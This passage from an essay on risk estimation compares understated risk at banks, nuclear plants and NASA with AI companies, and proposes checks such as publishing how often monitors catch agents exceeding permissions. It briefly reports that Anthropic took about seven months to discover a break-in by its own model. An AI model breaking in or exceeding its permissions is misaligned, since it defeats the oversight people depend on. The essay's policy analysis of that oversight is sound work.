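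In the early 1990s, American nuclear operators calculated the risk of core damage at their own reactors, and the results were generally around or below 1 in 10,000 a year. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 without another meltdown. The chance of such a record is about 67% if the annual risk per reactor is 1 in 10,000, and about 2% if it is 1 in 1,000. So the operators probably did not understate the risk by a factor of ten or more, but the record is too short to show whether the right figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

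At least five large power reactors worldwide have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one for every 4,000. That rate is higher than 1 in 10,000, though three of the five were at Fukushima and shared one cause. Particle colliders have so far caused no catastrophe, as the physicists who assessed them predicted, but a safe record is very weak evidence about risks as small as the ones they estimated.

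### What carries over to AI

The banks' behaviour gives some reason to think that AI companies' risk estimates would also fall if high ones had bad consequences for the companies. Many of the people who made the banks' estimates were experts, and regulators had approved their models. The estimates still drifted downward once capital requirements depended on them, apparently without anyone deciding to lie. An AI risk estimate relies much more on judgment than a default probability does, so it leaves more room for the same drift.

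The banks that understated their risk most were short of capital and did so in a crisis. This suggests that AI companies would understate theirs most when they urgently needed to release a model and expected a rule to stop them. Few rules would stop a release at present, so AI companies have less of this motive than the banks had. A law that made permission to release a model depend on the company's own risk estimate would strengthen that motive.

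The size of the banks' understatement is less likely to carry over to AI companies. An understatement of 20% or 30% would rarely change a decision about an AI model, but conditions limited how far the banks could understate their risk. A bank that reports 20% too little value at risk should have about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three, so its regulator has a good chance of noticing within a year. NASA's managers had no such check, and their figure was a thousand times lower than their engineers'. An AI company is closer to NASA in this respect, since a decade without a catastrophe would be almost as likely at a risk of 2% a year as at 0.9%. NASA is only one case, though, and its managers may never have done a proper calculation, so it can't establish how large an AI company's understatement would be.

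AI companies could count smaller failures, much as banks count exceptions. Before releasing an agent, a company could predict how often its monitors would catch the agent exceeding its permissions, then later publish the actual count. If the count was repeatedly several times higher than predicted, readers would have a reason to distrust the company's other estimates. Anthropic already has some of the necessary records from its search of hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins.

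These checks would be weaker than the banks' because a bank nearly always knows when it has lost money, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by its model. Banks' records can also be distorted under pressure. Mother Jones reports that JPMorgan's managers pushed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months. Being right about small failures also doesn't make a company right about catastrophes. Value at risk describes the worst day in 100, and a bank could predict those days perfectly without knowing how much it might lose on the worst day in 10,000.

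Regulators can also compare banks' risk estimates, because several banks estimate the default risk of the same borrower. Each AI company assesses its own models, and nobody else has the same access. A regulator could have two companies, or a company and an outside reviewer, rate the same model from the same evidence. Begley and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for banks, in which regulators judge each bank's exceptions against the average for all banks in the same quarter. That would distinguish a bank that was hiding its risk from one hit by the same unexpected losses as other banks.

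Banking regulators have tried to weaken the motive to report low risk as well. Behn and colleagues note, and support, the newer Basel rules' limits on how much a bank can reduce its capital by using its own model. An AI law could similarly require certain safeguards whatever risk the company reported. The company would then gain less by reporting a low figure, although a company whose risk really was low would have to pay for safeguards it didn't need.

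In each of the three accidents, somebody in the organisation had produced a more alarming figure or test result, and those in charge hadn't acted on it. An AI regulator could ask for such internal disagreements along with the official estimate. But investigators knew which warnings to look for because the accidents had already happened. A large AI company probably has hundreds of memos raising concerns, and a regulator reading them before any accident would have to decide which ones to believe.
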